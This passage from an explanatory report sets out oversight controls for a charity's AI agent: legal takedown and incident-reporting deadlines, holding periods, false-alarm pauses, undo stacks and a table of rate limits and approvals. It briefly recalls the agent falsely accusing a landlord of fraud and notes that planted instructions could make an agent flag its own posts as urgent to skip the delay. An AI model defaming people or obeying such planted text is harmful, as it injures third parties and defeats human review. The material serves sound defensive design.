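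MacKenzie draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to explain why such systems are dangerous. People need time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system, and they don't have it if the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that each event quickly sets off the next. MacKenzie cautions that nobody has tested the theory very systematically, but it helps explain how holding periods and staged release work. They loosen the coupling by delaying the consequences of an agent's mistake.

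### Legal deadlines for removal and reporting

Some laws set time limits for dealing with online harm or serious AI incidents. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Law | What someone must do | Time allowed | When the clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | A platform must remove the content or block access to it across the EU | 1 hour | It receives a removal order from a national authority | In force, under evaluation |
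| US Take It Down Act | A platform must remove intimate images shared without consent, and known identical copies | 48 hours | It receives a valid request | In force, with enforcement since 19 May 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large AI developer must report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | An AI developer must report a critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | In force since January 2026 |

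The EU's one-hour deadline is the shortest, but it starts only after an authority has found the content and issued an order. Ireland's police have reported issuing their first order (*Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*, Irish Examiner), although the regulation took effect there in 2024. An hour also gives a platform little time to question a bad order. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that the moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. The European Commission announced in February 2026 that it would complete its evaluation of the regulation (*European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, Digital Policy Alert, 2026). FRA notes that the evaluation should also cover fundamental rights.

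In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission takes complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests under the Take It Down Act. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person did not consent. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline to remind them of their duties. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the FTC has already sent warning letters to several platforms it did not name.

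The two state laws cover developers of the most powerful AI models. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

All four time limits start after someone has noticed the problem. Suppose someone posts an intimate image at 10 p.m. on Friday, and the person in it finds out and complains at 9 a.m. on Monday. The platform can still comply if it removes the image by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, when the image may have been online for 107 hours. In the Medicare case, deadlines like the two states' could have shortened only the 29 days between when OpenAI discovered the breach and when it reported it, and only if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident.

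None of these laws would help the landlord whom the charity's agent falsely accused of fraud. He would have to rely on defamation law, the platform's own complaints process or the charity's goodwill. Legal deadlines are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a deployer needs to act.

### What delays and stops cost

Delay can make an action useless. A notice that a night shelter has closed is little use four hours later, and a correction that waits in the same queue as ordinary posts may arrive after most people have read the original. The charity can exempt from the delay corrections written by staff and a few urgent notices whose wording staff approved in advance. The publishing tool should identify these messages itself, because if the agent could mark its own posts as urgent, someone could plant an instruction to make it do so.

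Automatic pauses also produce false alarms. If an agent takes 50 actions a day and the software wrongly pauses it after 1% of them, there will be about 15 false alarms in a 30-day month. If the agent makes one serious mistake a month and the software catches half of these, only about one pause in 31 is justified, and the manager would soon learn to press "resume" without looking.

Like the circuit breaker with its 15-second wait, the charity can require a warning sign to persist, or a second sign to appear, before anything stops. It can also pause only the affected function, so that a dispute over a post doesn't stop thank-you emails. But waiting lets a fast fault run longer, and pausing one function leaves the others working from the same misread news story.

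Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do damage. If the agent has cancelled one venue but not yet booked another, pausing it leaves the charity with nowhere to hold its event. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that someone can reverse them together. The charity could also have the agent book the new venue before cancelling the old one, and let routine pauses take effect only between groups of steps. An emergency stop should still work at any point. These measures can't recall emails that have already been sent, so the email service should keep a list of who has received the mailing and who needs a correction.

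### Settings for the charity's agent

The charity could combine these devices as follows. The numbers are invented, and the director would adjust them after seeing a normal month's work. The tools, not the agent's instructions, should enforce every limit.

| Action | Devices | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine replies | Wording from staff; 40 in any 24 hours; permission ends at 5 p.m.; automatic pause after two disputes | No |
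| Other replies | Permission ends at 5 p.m. | Yes |
| Posts about the charity's own events | Two in any 24 hours; four and a quarter working hours in a queue | Only if they name a private person |
| Thank-you emails | Wording from staff; one recipient each; 20 in any 24 hours | No |
| Mailings | 250 supporters first, the rest a day later | Yes |
| Advertisements | $50 in any 24 hours | New advertisements only |
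| Deletions | Ten in any 24 hours; 30 days in a pending folder | No |

Nobody is watching the agent between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. Without limits, a faulty agent that posted six times an hour would publish 384 posts in those 64 hours. With these settings, it could publish no posts or replies. The most it could do is spend $150 on advertisements that someone had already approved, move 30 items to the pending folder, and send 60 thank-you emails in the charity's own wording. Some of those emails might go to the wrong people, which would be embarrassing but not disastrous.

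The settings save less of the manager's time. On the busy day described earlier, the charity had already cut her decisions to 16. She would now have 12: ten difficult replies, the mailing and one new advertisement. The other advertising decision was a budget change, which the spending cap covers. She would also need to read the two posts in the queue, because the holding period gives no protection if she doesn't check them.

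A person still needs to approve the mailing, even though it goes out in stages. Sending it to 250 people first could keep a bad message from reaching the other 4,750, but the first 250 would still get it unless someone read it beforehand and stopped it.
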